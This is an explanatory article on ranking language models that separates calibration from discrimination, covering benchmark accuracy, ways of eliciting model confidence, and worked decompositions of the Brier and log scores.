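# Separating discrimination from calibration when ranking language models on accuracy

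## What an accuracy ranking measures and what it leaves out

Leaderboards rank language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known right answers. The score is usually accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A model can also attach a confidence to each answer, which is its estimate of the probability that the answer is right, or decline to answer. Accuracy ignores confidence and counts a declined question as a failure. Statisticians and meteorologists developed methods for grading such probabilities decades ago, mostly for weather forecasts, and these methods also apply to language models.

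### From many answers to one figure

SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, is a convenient place to watch an accuracy figure being made. The model under test receives a question with a single answer, for instance who won a certain engineering award in 2010. A second language model then compares the reply with a reference answer and grades it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, who built the benchmark at OpenAI, gave the grader three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. "I don't know" falls under the third. A reply that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect even if the model adds that it is not sure. Accuracy is the number of correct replies divided by 4,326. (Wei and colleagues put the error rate of the benchmark itself at around 3%, so a faultless model would still fall slightly short of 100%.)

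Accuracy counts only correct replies, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Most benchmarks don't record the difference between them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten evaluations from four influential leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives very little. On SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software repair problems, a patch that doesn't work earns the same score as a note that the model couldn't find a fix.

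Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, and the results show how much an accuracy ranking can hide. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. An accuracy ranking puts o4-mini first by 4.6 points, but o4-mini also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. It was right on about 21% of the questions it attempted, against about 43% for GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports similar results for gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% declined, against 24%, 75% and 1% for o4-mini. Which model is preferable depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who relies on it, and accuracy doesn't measure that.

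Two models that never decline to answer can have the same accuracy but differ in how predictably they fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. A user can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails on, but has to check every result from the second.

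### Confidence, calibration, discrimination and abstention

This section uses four terms to describe what accuracy leaves out. *Confidence* is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that its answer is correct, so an answer of "Canberra" with confidence 0.9 has an estimated 90% chance of being right. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and how often answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 40 of 50 answers with confidence 0.8 are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the scale of the numbers. The separation is complete if, for example, every right answer has confidence 0.6 and every wrong one has 0.5. *Abstention* is declining to answer, such as replying "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday.

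Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. An ECE of 0 is perfect. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) notes that AUROC is unaffected by calibration. It depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, so halving them all would not change it.

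A model can have calibration, discrimination or sensible abstention without the other two. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and attaches confidence 0.7 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Someone with time to check 30 answers couldn't use the confidence scores to choose which ones, and checking 30 at random would catch nine of the 30 errors on average.

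Now suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.99 to each of the 70 right answers and 0.98 to each of the 30 wrong ones. Discrimination is perfect, since a cut-off between the two values would discard every error and keep every right answer. But calibration is very poor, because these confidences imply about one wrong answer in the hundred when there are actually 30.

A model can abstain well and still have poor discrimination and calibration on the questions it answers. Suppose a model declines 30 of the 100 questions, all of which it would have got wrong, and answers the other 70 with confidence 1, getting 50 right. Its confidence is the same for all 70 answers, so it does not discriminate between the right and wrong ones. That confidence is also too high, because only 71% of the answers are right.

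A model's accuracy also doesn't determine its calibration, which Kalai and colleagues illustrate with two extreme cases. A model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time has no calibration error, while one that answers every question correctly with the same reported confidence has the largest calibration error possible. They conclude that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination, meaning plausible falsehoods in a model's output.

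These cases are invented, but real models show milder versions of them. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably in the recent ones. Discrimination had not improved on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and it was worse in some of the newest models.

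### Four sources of a confidence number

All of this requires a confidence number for each answer. Researchers usually get this number in one of four ways, which differ in what they measure and what they need.

The most direct way to measure a language model's confidence in an answer is to read its token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the confidence in option B. Kadavath and colleagues found that their large models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests in this format. Free-form answers are harder because they run over several tokens, whose probabilities must be combined, and because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first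 US president" split the probability between them, although both are right. The method therefore measures confidence in a wording, which may be lower than confidence in the fact.

It also needs access that outsiders often lack. Most commercial APIs do not provide token probabilities, according to *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), though *LLM-FACETS* (2026) lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that do. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that these probabilities may be less reliable for recent reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. One plausible reason is that the workings have usually settled the answer before the model states it, so the answer's tokens get probabilities near 1 even if the workings expressed doubt.

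The second source is a stated percentage. The prompt asks the model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage, which the evaluator records. This works with any model that returns text, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that it takes a single run of the model. But the numbers can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) trained to follow instructions state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes high stated confidence in wrong answers across several families of models. When those models declined to answer, they stated confidence near zero, which added little to the refusal itself.

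Kadavath and colleagues propose a third method, P(True). The model first answers the question. A second prompt then shows it the question and its proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability that the model gives to "(A)" is the confidence. This avoids the problem of competing wordings, because the model chooses only between two labels. The method requires a second prompt and, in its original form, token probabilities. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) notes that an evaluator without token probabilities can ask the same question and read the reply. A single reply then shows only whether the model judges the answer true or false, not how confident it is.

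P(True) is sensitive to how the evaluator sets it up. In the 2022 experiments, it was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Changing the prompt can therefore change a model's calibration while leaving its discrimination roughly the same.

The last source is agreement among repeated answers. The evaluator asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and takes the share of replies that give the most common answer as the model's confidence. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but each repeat adds to the cost, and the evaluator needs a rule for deciding when two replies give the same answer. Wei and colleagues compared text strings, while most such methods compare meanings. Agreement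 can also mislead, because a model that makes the same mistake every time will receive full confidence in it.

None of the four is the same as the tone of an ordinary reply. A user who asks a plain question sees fluent prose with no confidence score, and *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cautions against equating how certain that prose sounds with the confidence a researcher elicits.

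Different sources of confidence can also give conflicting results for a single model. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, consistently overstated it. When they repeated each question 100 times instead, the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly matched its accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because the stated percentage applies to a single reply, while the frequency applies to the most common of 100 answers, which may differ from that reply.

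Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, removed that difficulty by holding the answers fixed. Using five open models and four question sets, they scored the same answers by stated confidence and by token probability. They also varied the text before the answer when measuring token probabilities. The averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set were as follows.

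| Source of confidence | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence after both the bare question and the original prompt, but they were worse at discrimination after the bare question and better after the original prompt. Their ECE was almost the same in both cases, but the errors mostly ran in opposite directions. Confidence averaged 0.149 after the bare question and was mostly too low, while it averaged 0.732 after the original prompt and was always too high. Kim and Kang found a similar shift in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters. A leaderboard that added a confidence column without naming the source of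 the scores and the prompt would be ranking models partly on how confidence was measured.

### The model as a forecaster

Whatever its source, the confidence number can be read as the model's forecast of whether its answer is correct. The answer is either correct or incorrect, however many possible answers the question has, so the same forecasting scores work for trivia, mathematics and computer code.

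Weather forecasters faced this problem before language models existed, because a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any one day. Glenn Brier proposed a score for such forecasts in 1950, and in 1973 Allan Murphy split it into parts that separate calibration from discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses.

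Two language models given the same question usually forecast different events, because each forecasts whether its own answer is correct, and the answers may differ. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, use the term generative calibration for calibration measured on a model's own answers, as distinct from a test in which both models judge a common pool of answers. Comparing two models on their own answers is therefore more like comparing weather forecasters in two towns with different climates than two in the same town, with accuracy corresponding to the local frequency of rain. In a town where it rains on 95 days in 100, a forecaster who announces a 95% chance of rain every morning will be calibrated and seldom surprised, without being able to tell which days will be dry.

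## Splitting the Brier score into calibration and discrimination

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in a single number. Murphy's 1973 identity separates them again, and deriving it takes only school algebra.

### The definition

The Brier score of one answer is the squared difference between its confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With confidence 0.9, a right answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A model's score is the average over all its answers. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, counted the squared difference once for "rain" and once for "no rain", so the original scale ran from 0 to 2. Most later work on yes-or-no outcomes counts it only once.

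Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than their real estimate. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.30 for stating 1, and 0.25 for stating 0.5. In general, if the true chance is p and the stated confidence is c, the expected penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when c equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

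Hoessly (2025) describes two consequences of the formula in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. First, an error of 0.1 in the stated probability adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability is. Second, the p(1 − p) term remains even when the forecast equals the true probability, so a perfect forecaster of uncertain events has an expected score above 0. In Hoessly's simulations with true probabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.167.

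### Two models, 100 questions

In this invented example, an older and a newer model answer the same 100 questions, each using only two levels of confidence. We ignore sampling error for now and treat the counts as the models' true frequencies.

| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Older | 0.30 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Newer | 0.95 | 80 | 60 | 75% |
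| Newer | 0.85 | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The older model gets 60 answers right and the newer one gets 70, so an accuracy ranking puts the newer model first by ten points.

The older model's Brier score, computed directly from the definition, is 0.150. Its squared errors sum to 45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 = 4.5 for the answers with confidence 0.9 and 15 × 0.49 + 35 × 0.09 = 10.5 for those with confidence 0.3, a total of 15 over 100 answers.

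For the newer model, the answers with confidence 0.95 add 60 × 0.0025 + 20 × 0.9025 = 18.2 to the sum of squared errors, and those with confidence 0.85 add 10 × 0.0225 + 10 × 0.7225 = 7.45. The total is 25.65 over 100 answers, which gives a score of 0.2565. The 30 wrong answers, all with confidence of at least 0.85, account for 25.275 of the total. The older model's 40 wrong answers add only 7.2 to its sum, because most of them had a confidence of 0.3.

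Accuracy therefore improved while the Brier score got much worse. The two totals don't show how much of this worsening comes from overstated confidence and how much from a weaker separation of right answers from wrong ones.

### Deriving Murphy's identity

Murphy's derivation of the decomposition was long. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that adding and subtracting the right quantity is enough to derive it, and the steps below use the same idea.

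Start by putting all answers with the same confidence into one group. Call the group's confidence c and the share of its answers that are right s. Each answer has an outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Now add and subtract s inside the difference that the Brier score squares:

c − y = (c − s) + (s − y)

Squaring both sides gives three pieces:

(c − y)² = (c − s)² + 2(c − s)(s − y) + (s − y)²

Next, average each piece over the group.

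- (c − s)² is the same for every answer in the group, so averaging leaves it unchanged.
- The middle piece averages to zero. The average of y within the group is s, so the differences s − y cancel out.
- (s − y)² equals (1 − s)² for the right answers, which are a share s of the group, and s² for the rest. Its average is s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s², which simplifies to s(1 − s).

The result for one group is:

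Brier score of the group = (c − s)² + s(1 − s)

For the newer model's 80 answers with confidence 0.95, this gives 0.20² + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.2275, which matches the direct calculation of 18.2 / 80.

Averaging over all the answers, so that larger groups count for more, gives a split into two parts:

Brier score = average of (c − s)² + average of s(1 − s)

The average of (c − s)² is the calibration term. The other average still mixes the model's overall accuracy with its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. To pull these apart, call the overall accuracy a and repeat the trick with s in the middle:

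y − a = (y − s) + (s − a)

Squaring and averaging over all answers removes the cross term for the same reason as before. The left side becomes a(1 − a), so:

a(1 − a) = average of s(1 − s) + average of (s − a)²

Solving this for the average of s(1 − s) and substituting it into the two-part split gives Murphy's identity:

Brier score = average of (c − s)² − average of (s − a)² + a(1 − a)

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty term

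Murphy called the calibration term "reliability", which can confuse newcomers because a high value means poor calibration. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls the three parts miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty.

The older model's calibration term is 0 because 90% of its answers with confidence 0.9 are right and 30% of those with confidence 0.3 are. Its resolution is 0.5 × 0.30² + 0.5 × 0.30² = 0.090, since each group's share of right answers is 30 points from the overall 60%.

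For the newer model, the calibration term is 0.8 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.35² = 0.0565. Its groups are right 75% and 50% of the time, which is close to the overall 70%, so resolution is only 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.010.

| | Older model | Newer model | Effect on the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.0565 | 0.0565 worse |
| Resolution | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.080 worse |
| Uncertainty term | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.030 better |
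| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.2565 | 0.1065 worse |

Both totals match the direct calculation. The gain in accuracy improved the score by 0.030, but miscalibration worsened it by almost twice that amount, and the loss of resolution worsened it even more.

The identity is exact if every answer in a group has the same confidence. When a model states many different values, such as 0.87, 0.91 and 0.93, the groups become tiny, so evaluators usually pool nearby values into bins. The three terms may then fail to add up to the Brier score. Siegert computes each term as a difference between two Brier scores, so the terms always add up.

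### What moves each term

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) divides forecasting into two tasks, sorting days into bins and labeling each bin with a probability. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on wet days and 0% on dry days has a Brier score of 0, while one who says 50% every day scores 0.25. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from sorting. A forecaster who says 75% on wet days and 25% on dry days sorts perfectly but uses the wrong labels, and scores 0.0625.

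The calibration term depends on the labels. It grows with the square of the gap between confidence and the share of right answers, so one gap of 0.2 adds as much to the term as four gaps of 0.1 in groups of the same size. ECE, which averages the same gaps without squaring them, is 0.23 for the newer model.

Resolution depends only on how the answers are grouped, so changing every 0.95 to 0.75 doesn't change it as long as the same answers stay together. It is zero if all groups have the same share of right answers, and it reaches its maximum, the uncertainty term, if the answers in each group are either all right or all wrong. Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, interprets resolution as the variance of the groups' shares of right answers.

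Resolution also ignores whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.1 to all of its 60 right answers and 0.9 to all of its 40 wrong ones. Its resolution is 0.24, the maximum at that accuracy, even though its AUROC is 0. The calibration term penalizes the mismatch and is 0.81. Anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse the confidences and identify every error.

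The uncertainty term depends on accuracy alone. For football matches, Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, describes it as out of the forecaster's control, because forecasts do not change results. A language model does affect the term, because the event is whether its own answer is correct, and a better model is correct more often. The term is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right, and falls towards zero on either side. When a model improves from 30% to 50% accuracy, its uncertainty term rises from 0.21 to 0.25. If its calibration term and resolution stay the same, its Brier score gets worse by 0.04 because it answers more questions correctly.

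### Recalibration

The calibration term is the easiest of the three to reduce. Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the share of right answers observed at that level. For the newer model, 0.95 becomes 0.75 and 0.85 becomes 0.50. The answers don't change, so the accuracy doesn't either, and the groups stay the same. Only the calibration term changes, dropping to zero.

In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier discussed in 1950, rain followed about 7% of those below 0.20 and only half of those at 0.80 or above. The forecasts separated wetter occasions from drier ones, but the high probabilities were much too high, and Brier similarly advised the forecaster to adjust the scale.

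Siegert proves that each of the three terms can be calculated from the Brier scores of the stated confidence, the recalibrated confidence, and a constant forecast equal to the overall accuracy.

| Confidence attached to the answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.150 | 0.2565 |
| Recalibrated | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Overall accuracy on every answer | 0.240 | 0.210 |

The calibration term is how much recalibrating the stated confidence improves the score. The resolution term is how much the recalibrated confidence improves on the constant, and the uncertainty term is the constant's score. The newer model's stated confidence scores worse than the constant, so a user who ignored it and assumed a 70% chance for every answer would get a better Brier score. Even after recalibration, its confidence improves on the constant by only 0.010.

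Recalibration therefore lowers the newer model's Brier score from 0.2565 to 0.200, which is still worse than the older model's 0.150. The remaining gap of 0.050 comes from lost discrimination. The newer model's resolution is 0.080 lower, and its higher accuracy offsets only 0.030 of that. Recalibration can't restore the resolution because it assigns the same new value to every answer at 0.95, both the 60 right and the 20 wrong.

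This matters to someone who has time to check only some of the answers. With the older model, checking the 50 answers at confidence 0.3 catches 35 of the 40 errors and leaves five among the rest. With the newer model, checking the 20 answers at 0.85 catches ten of the 30 errors and leaves 20 among the other 80. Someone who checks nothing is better off with the newer model, which makes ten fewer errors.

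The calculation so far uses hindsight, since the evaluator already knows which answers were right. In practice, the correction has to come from earlier questions. Foster and Hart give a procedure for rain forecasts that replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the previous days that had the same forecast. They prove that, in the long run, this lowers the Brier score by as much as the correction in hindsight would, for any sequence of weather.

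The size of the calibration term depends on the recalibration method. Siegert analysed 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before, which had a Brier score of 0.139. Replacing the forecasts with observed frequencies in five bins lowered the score to 0.116, while fitting a smooth curve lowered it only to 0.128. Binning therefore gives a calibration term about twice as large, and it also gives a higher estimate of resolution.

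### Calibration and refinement

Many statisticians stop at the two-part split, before overall accuracy enters the derivation, and call the average of s(1 − s) the refinement term. It equals the uncertainty term minus resolution, and it is also the Brier score that remains after recalibration. It is 0.150 for the older model and 0.200 for the newer one. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) traces this version to Sanders (1963), Murphy (1972), and DeGroot and Fienberg (1983).

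Refinement can be defined without the Brier score. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, considered two calibrated forecasters who predict rain in the same place. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who saw only A's forecasts could reproduce the statistical pattern of B's by adding randomness. The least refined calibrated forecaster gives the long-run frequency of rain every day, and the most refined one gives only 0% or 100% and is always right. Someone could turn the older model's 0.9s and 0.3s into a constant 0.6 by discarding information, but could not recover the two groups from the 0.6s alone.

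DeGroot and Fienberg proved that any forecaster's score under any proper scoring rule, including the log score, is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. They also showed that recalibration brings the calibration part to its best possible value and leaves the refinement part unchanged.

They looked beyond calibration because a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency is well calibrated but, as they put it, "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows that frequency. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* cites a stronger result from Foster and Vohra in 1998, that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score tests expertise better than calibration alone, because refinement requires knowledge.

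The three-part version is more informative for ranking language models. DeGroot and Fienberg's forecasters faced the same weather, so they had the same uncertainty term and any difference in refinement was a difference in resolution. Two models with different accuracy have different uncertainty terms. The refinement term worsens by 0.050 between the older and the newer model, and the three-part version shows that this is a 0.080 loss of resolution partly offset by a 0.030 gain from accuracy.

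### Equal totals with different parts

A total Brier score can give little information about forecasts. For example, Foulley used a simple statistical model to forecast 384 Champions League group-stage matches and scored the home-win and draw probabilities separately. The two Brier scores are the same to four decimal places.

| Event | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score |
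|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.0035 | 0.0644 | 0.2458 | 0.1849 |
| Draw | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 0.1875 | 0.1849 |

The forecasts separated likely home wins from unlikely ones fairly well, but they hardly distinguished draws from other results. Draws are rarer than home wins, so their uncertainty term is smaller, which happens to cancel out their lower resolution.

The same thing can happen at equal accuracy. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 answers right. The first states confidence 0.6 every time and has a Brier score of 0.2400. The second states 0.51 on every right answer and 0.49 on every wrong one, and scores 0.2401. Recalibration would not improve the first model's score, but it would bring the second's down to 0. Bröcker notes more generally that poor calibration in one forecaster can outweigh poor resolution in another, so we can't tell from the score alone which of them knows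 more.

Publishing accuracy alongside the Brier score only partly separates calibration from discrimination. Accuracy determines the uncertainty term, and subtracting that term from the Brier score leaves the calibration term minus resolution. For the newer model, the difference is 0.2565 − 0.210 = 0.0465. A reader can tell that miscalibration adds more to the score than resolution subtracts, but not whether the two terms are 0.0565 and 0.010 or 0.2465 and 0.200. Perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score to 0.200 in the first case and to 0.010, which is nearly perfect, in the second. Separating the two terms requires the number of answers and the share that were correct at each confidence level.

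A lower Brier score therefore does not prove better calibration, though the claim that it does is common. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the Brier score as a calibration metric and takes lower scores to mean that a model is well calibrated. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) more accurately describes it as a joint measure of discrimination and calibration.

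A small example refutes the claim. A model that gets 70 of 100 answers right and states 0.7 every time has a calibration term of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21. Another model also gets 70 right, but states 0.8 on every right answer and 0.2 on every wrong one. Its calibration term and Brier score are both 0.04, so it has a much better Brier score than the first model even though it is worse calibrated.

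Hoessly found the same problem in simulations based on health data. Predictions of osteoporosis that were all 0.1 too high had a median Brier score of 0.064, while predictions of smoking that matched the true probabilities scored 0.168. About 7% of people in the data had osteoporosis and 26% smoked, so the uncertainty term was much smaller for osteoporosis.

Hoessly also compared two kinds of error on the same simulated outcomes. Adding 0.1 to every true probability gave a median Brier score of 0.176, and so did randomly adding or subtracting 0.1. The constant shift is a calibration error, which subtracting 0.1 from every forecast would correct. But the random errors mostly cancel out within each level of stated probability, so they mainly reduce resolution, and recalibration would do little to improve the score.

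The claim does hold when the answers and their grouping stay fixed and only the stated numbers change, as in recalibration. Any fall in the Brier score is then a fall in the calibration term. A low Brier score also limits how bad calibration can be, because the refinement term is never negative, so the calibration term can't exceed the score. For most models that limit is loose. The newer model's Brier score is 0.2565, for example, while its calibration term is 0.0565.

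## The log score and other proper scores

The Brier score is one of infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules. The best-known alternative is the log score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. It splits into the same three parts but penalizes confident errors much more heavily, so switching from one score to the other can change which of two models ranks higher.

### Surprise, entropy and divergence

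The log score of one answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With confidence 0.9, a right answer scores −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and a wrong one scores −ln 0.1 = 2.303. A model's score is the average over its answers, and lower is better. All figures below use natural logarithms. Some authors use base 2 and report the score in bits; dividing these figures by 0.693 converts them.

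Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, explain the score as a measure of surprise. An event certain to happen causes no surprise. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 0.693, or one bit, and a flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of 6.9, or about ten bits. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so if the answers are independent, the log score ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to the whole record of outcomes, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out.

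*Entropy* is the average surprise of someone who knows the true probability. If a share s of answers is right, the entropy is:

H(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

The log score's uncertainty term is highest, at 0.693, when half the answers are right, and falls to zero when all or none are. The Brier score's uncertainty term, s(1 − s), where s is the share of right answers, peaks and reaches zero at the same points.

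*Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the extra surprise that comes from using the wrong probability. Suppose a model states 0.95 and 75% of its answers are right. Its average surprise is 0.75 × 0.051 + 0.25 × 2.996 = 0.787. Someone who stated 0.75 would average H(0.75) = 0.562, so the divergence is the difference, 0.225. For observed share s and stated confidence c, the formula is:

D(s, c) = s ln(s / c) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s) / (1 − c))

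The divergence is zero if c equals s and positive otherwise, so the log score is strictly proper. The divergence is not symmetric in c and s. A model that states 0.75 and is right 95% of the time loses only 0.144.

### The same three parts

As with the Brier score, start by grouping the answers that have the same confidence. The average surprise in a group is the entropy plus the divergence:

Log score of the group = D(s, c) + H(s)

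Now consider someone who states the overall accuracy, a, for every answer. That person's log score is H(a) over the whole set and D(s, a) + H(s) within each group. Averaging over the groups, with larger groups counting for more, gives:

H(a) = average of D(s, a) + average of H(s)

Solving this for the average of H(s) and substituting it into the average of the group scores gives the full split:

Log score = average of D(s, c) − average of D(s, a) + H(a)

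Log score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty term

For the older model, resolution is 0.5 × 0.226 + 0.5 × 0.184 = 0.205, and the calibration term is again zero. For the newer model, the calibration term is 0.8 × 0.225 + 0.2 × 0.337 = 0.247.

| | Older model | Newer model | Effect on the log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.247 | 0.247 worse |
| Resolution | 0.205 | 0.022 | 0.183 worse |
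| Uncertainty term | 0.673 | 0.611 | 0.062 better |
| Log score | 0.468 | 0.836 | 0.368 worse |

A direct calculation gives the same totals. The newer model's surprises sum to 83.6 over the 100 answers, and 59.9 of that comes from the 20 wrong answers with confidence 0.95.

Weijs and colleagues interpret the uncertainty term as missing information, resolution as correct information and the calibration term as wrong information. For someone who knows only the older model's accuracy, the missing information about whether a given answer is right is 0.673, and the model's confidence supplies 0.205 of it, or about 30%. The newer model's confidence supplies about 4% of what is missing, along with 11 times as much wrong information.

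Both scores rank the older model first. The loss of resolution worsened the newer model's Brier score more than miscalibration did (0.080 against 0.0565). Miscalibration worsened its log score more (0.247 against 0.183), because the newer model is overconfident at probabilities close to 1, where the log score penalizes overconfidence most severely. Recalibration would lower the newer model's log score to 0.588, still much worse than the older model's 0.468.

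### Bröcker's theorem

Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits in this way, for any finite number of possible outcomes. Each score has its own entropy, the expected score of a forecaster who states the true probability s, and its own divergence, the expected extra penalty for stating c instead. For the Brier score, the entropy is s(1 − s) and the divergence is (c − s)².

The proof follows the steps above and needs only two facts. First, strict propriety makes the divergence positive unless the forecaster states the true probability. Second, the expected score of a fixed forecast is linear in the share of correct answers, so its average over the groups depends only on overall accuracy. The result extends DeGroot and Fienberg's split, which covered only yes-or-no outcomes.

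Bröcker also argues that calibration and resolution are desirable for reasons unrelated to scores, so they aren't just by-products of the theorem's formula. Calibration is desirable because people who read "80%" expect the event to happen 80% of the time. For resolution, Bröcker builds on DeGroot and Fienberg's comparison of forecasters, and shows that a forecaster who could reproduce another's forecasts by adding randomness to their own has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score.

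This guarantee covers only some pairs of forecasters. Often neither one's forecasts can reproduce the other's, and Bröcker expects the ranking in such cases to depend on the choice of score.

### Where the scores disagree

Suppose 75% of a model's answers are right. Stated confidences of 0.95 and 0.55 are then both off by 0.20. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) compares how proper scores treat such pairs. The Brier score gives both forecasts the same expected score, while the log score favors the one closer to 0.5. The less common spherical score favors the more extreme forecast. It divides the probability given to what happened by the square root of c² + (1 − c)², where c is the stated confidence, and higher scores are better. The table gives the expected loss relative to stating 0.75.

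| Score | Stating 0.95 | Stating 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.225 | 0.086 |
| Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Spherical | 0.028 | 0.052 |

Machete also proved that the log and Brier scores can rank two forecasts in opposite orders. This happens when the overconfident forecast has a slightly smaller error than the underconfident one. For example, suppose two models each get 75 of 100 answers right. The first always states a confidence of 0.90, and the second always states 0.55.

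| Model | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Always states 0.90 | 0.210 | 0.655 |
| Always states 0.55 | 0.2275 | 0.648 |

The first model has the better Brier score, and the second has the better log score. Both have the same accuracy and no resolution, so the two rankings differ only on which model is better calibrated.

Evidence on how often the choice of score matters is mixed. Machete cites a 2007 comparison by Bickel in which the quadratic, spherical and log scores ranked competing forecasts differently, and a 2011 study of UK inflation forecasts in which the scores mostly agreed. *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule* suggests that researchers often find little difference because they usually compare only a few popular rules. It reports that conclusions varied greatly when a wider family of proper scores was applied to forecasts of world events. Waghmare and Ziegel note that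 proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so asking more questions would not settle such disagreements.

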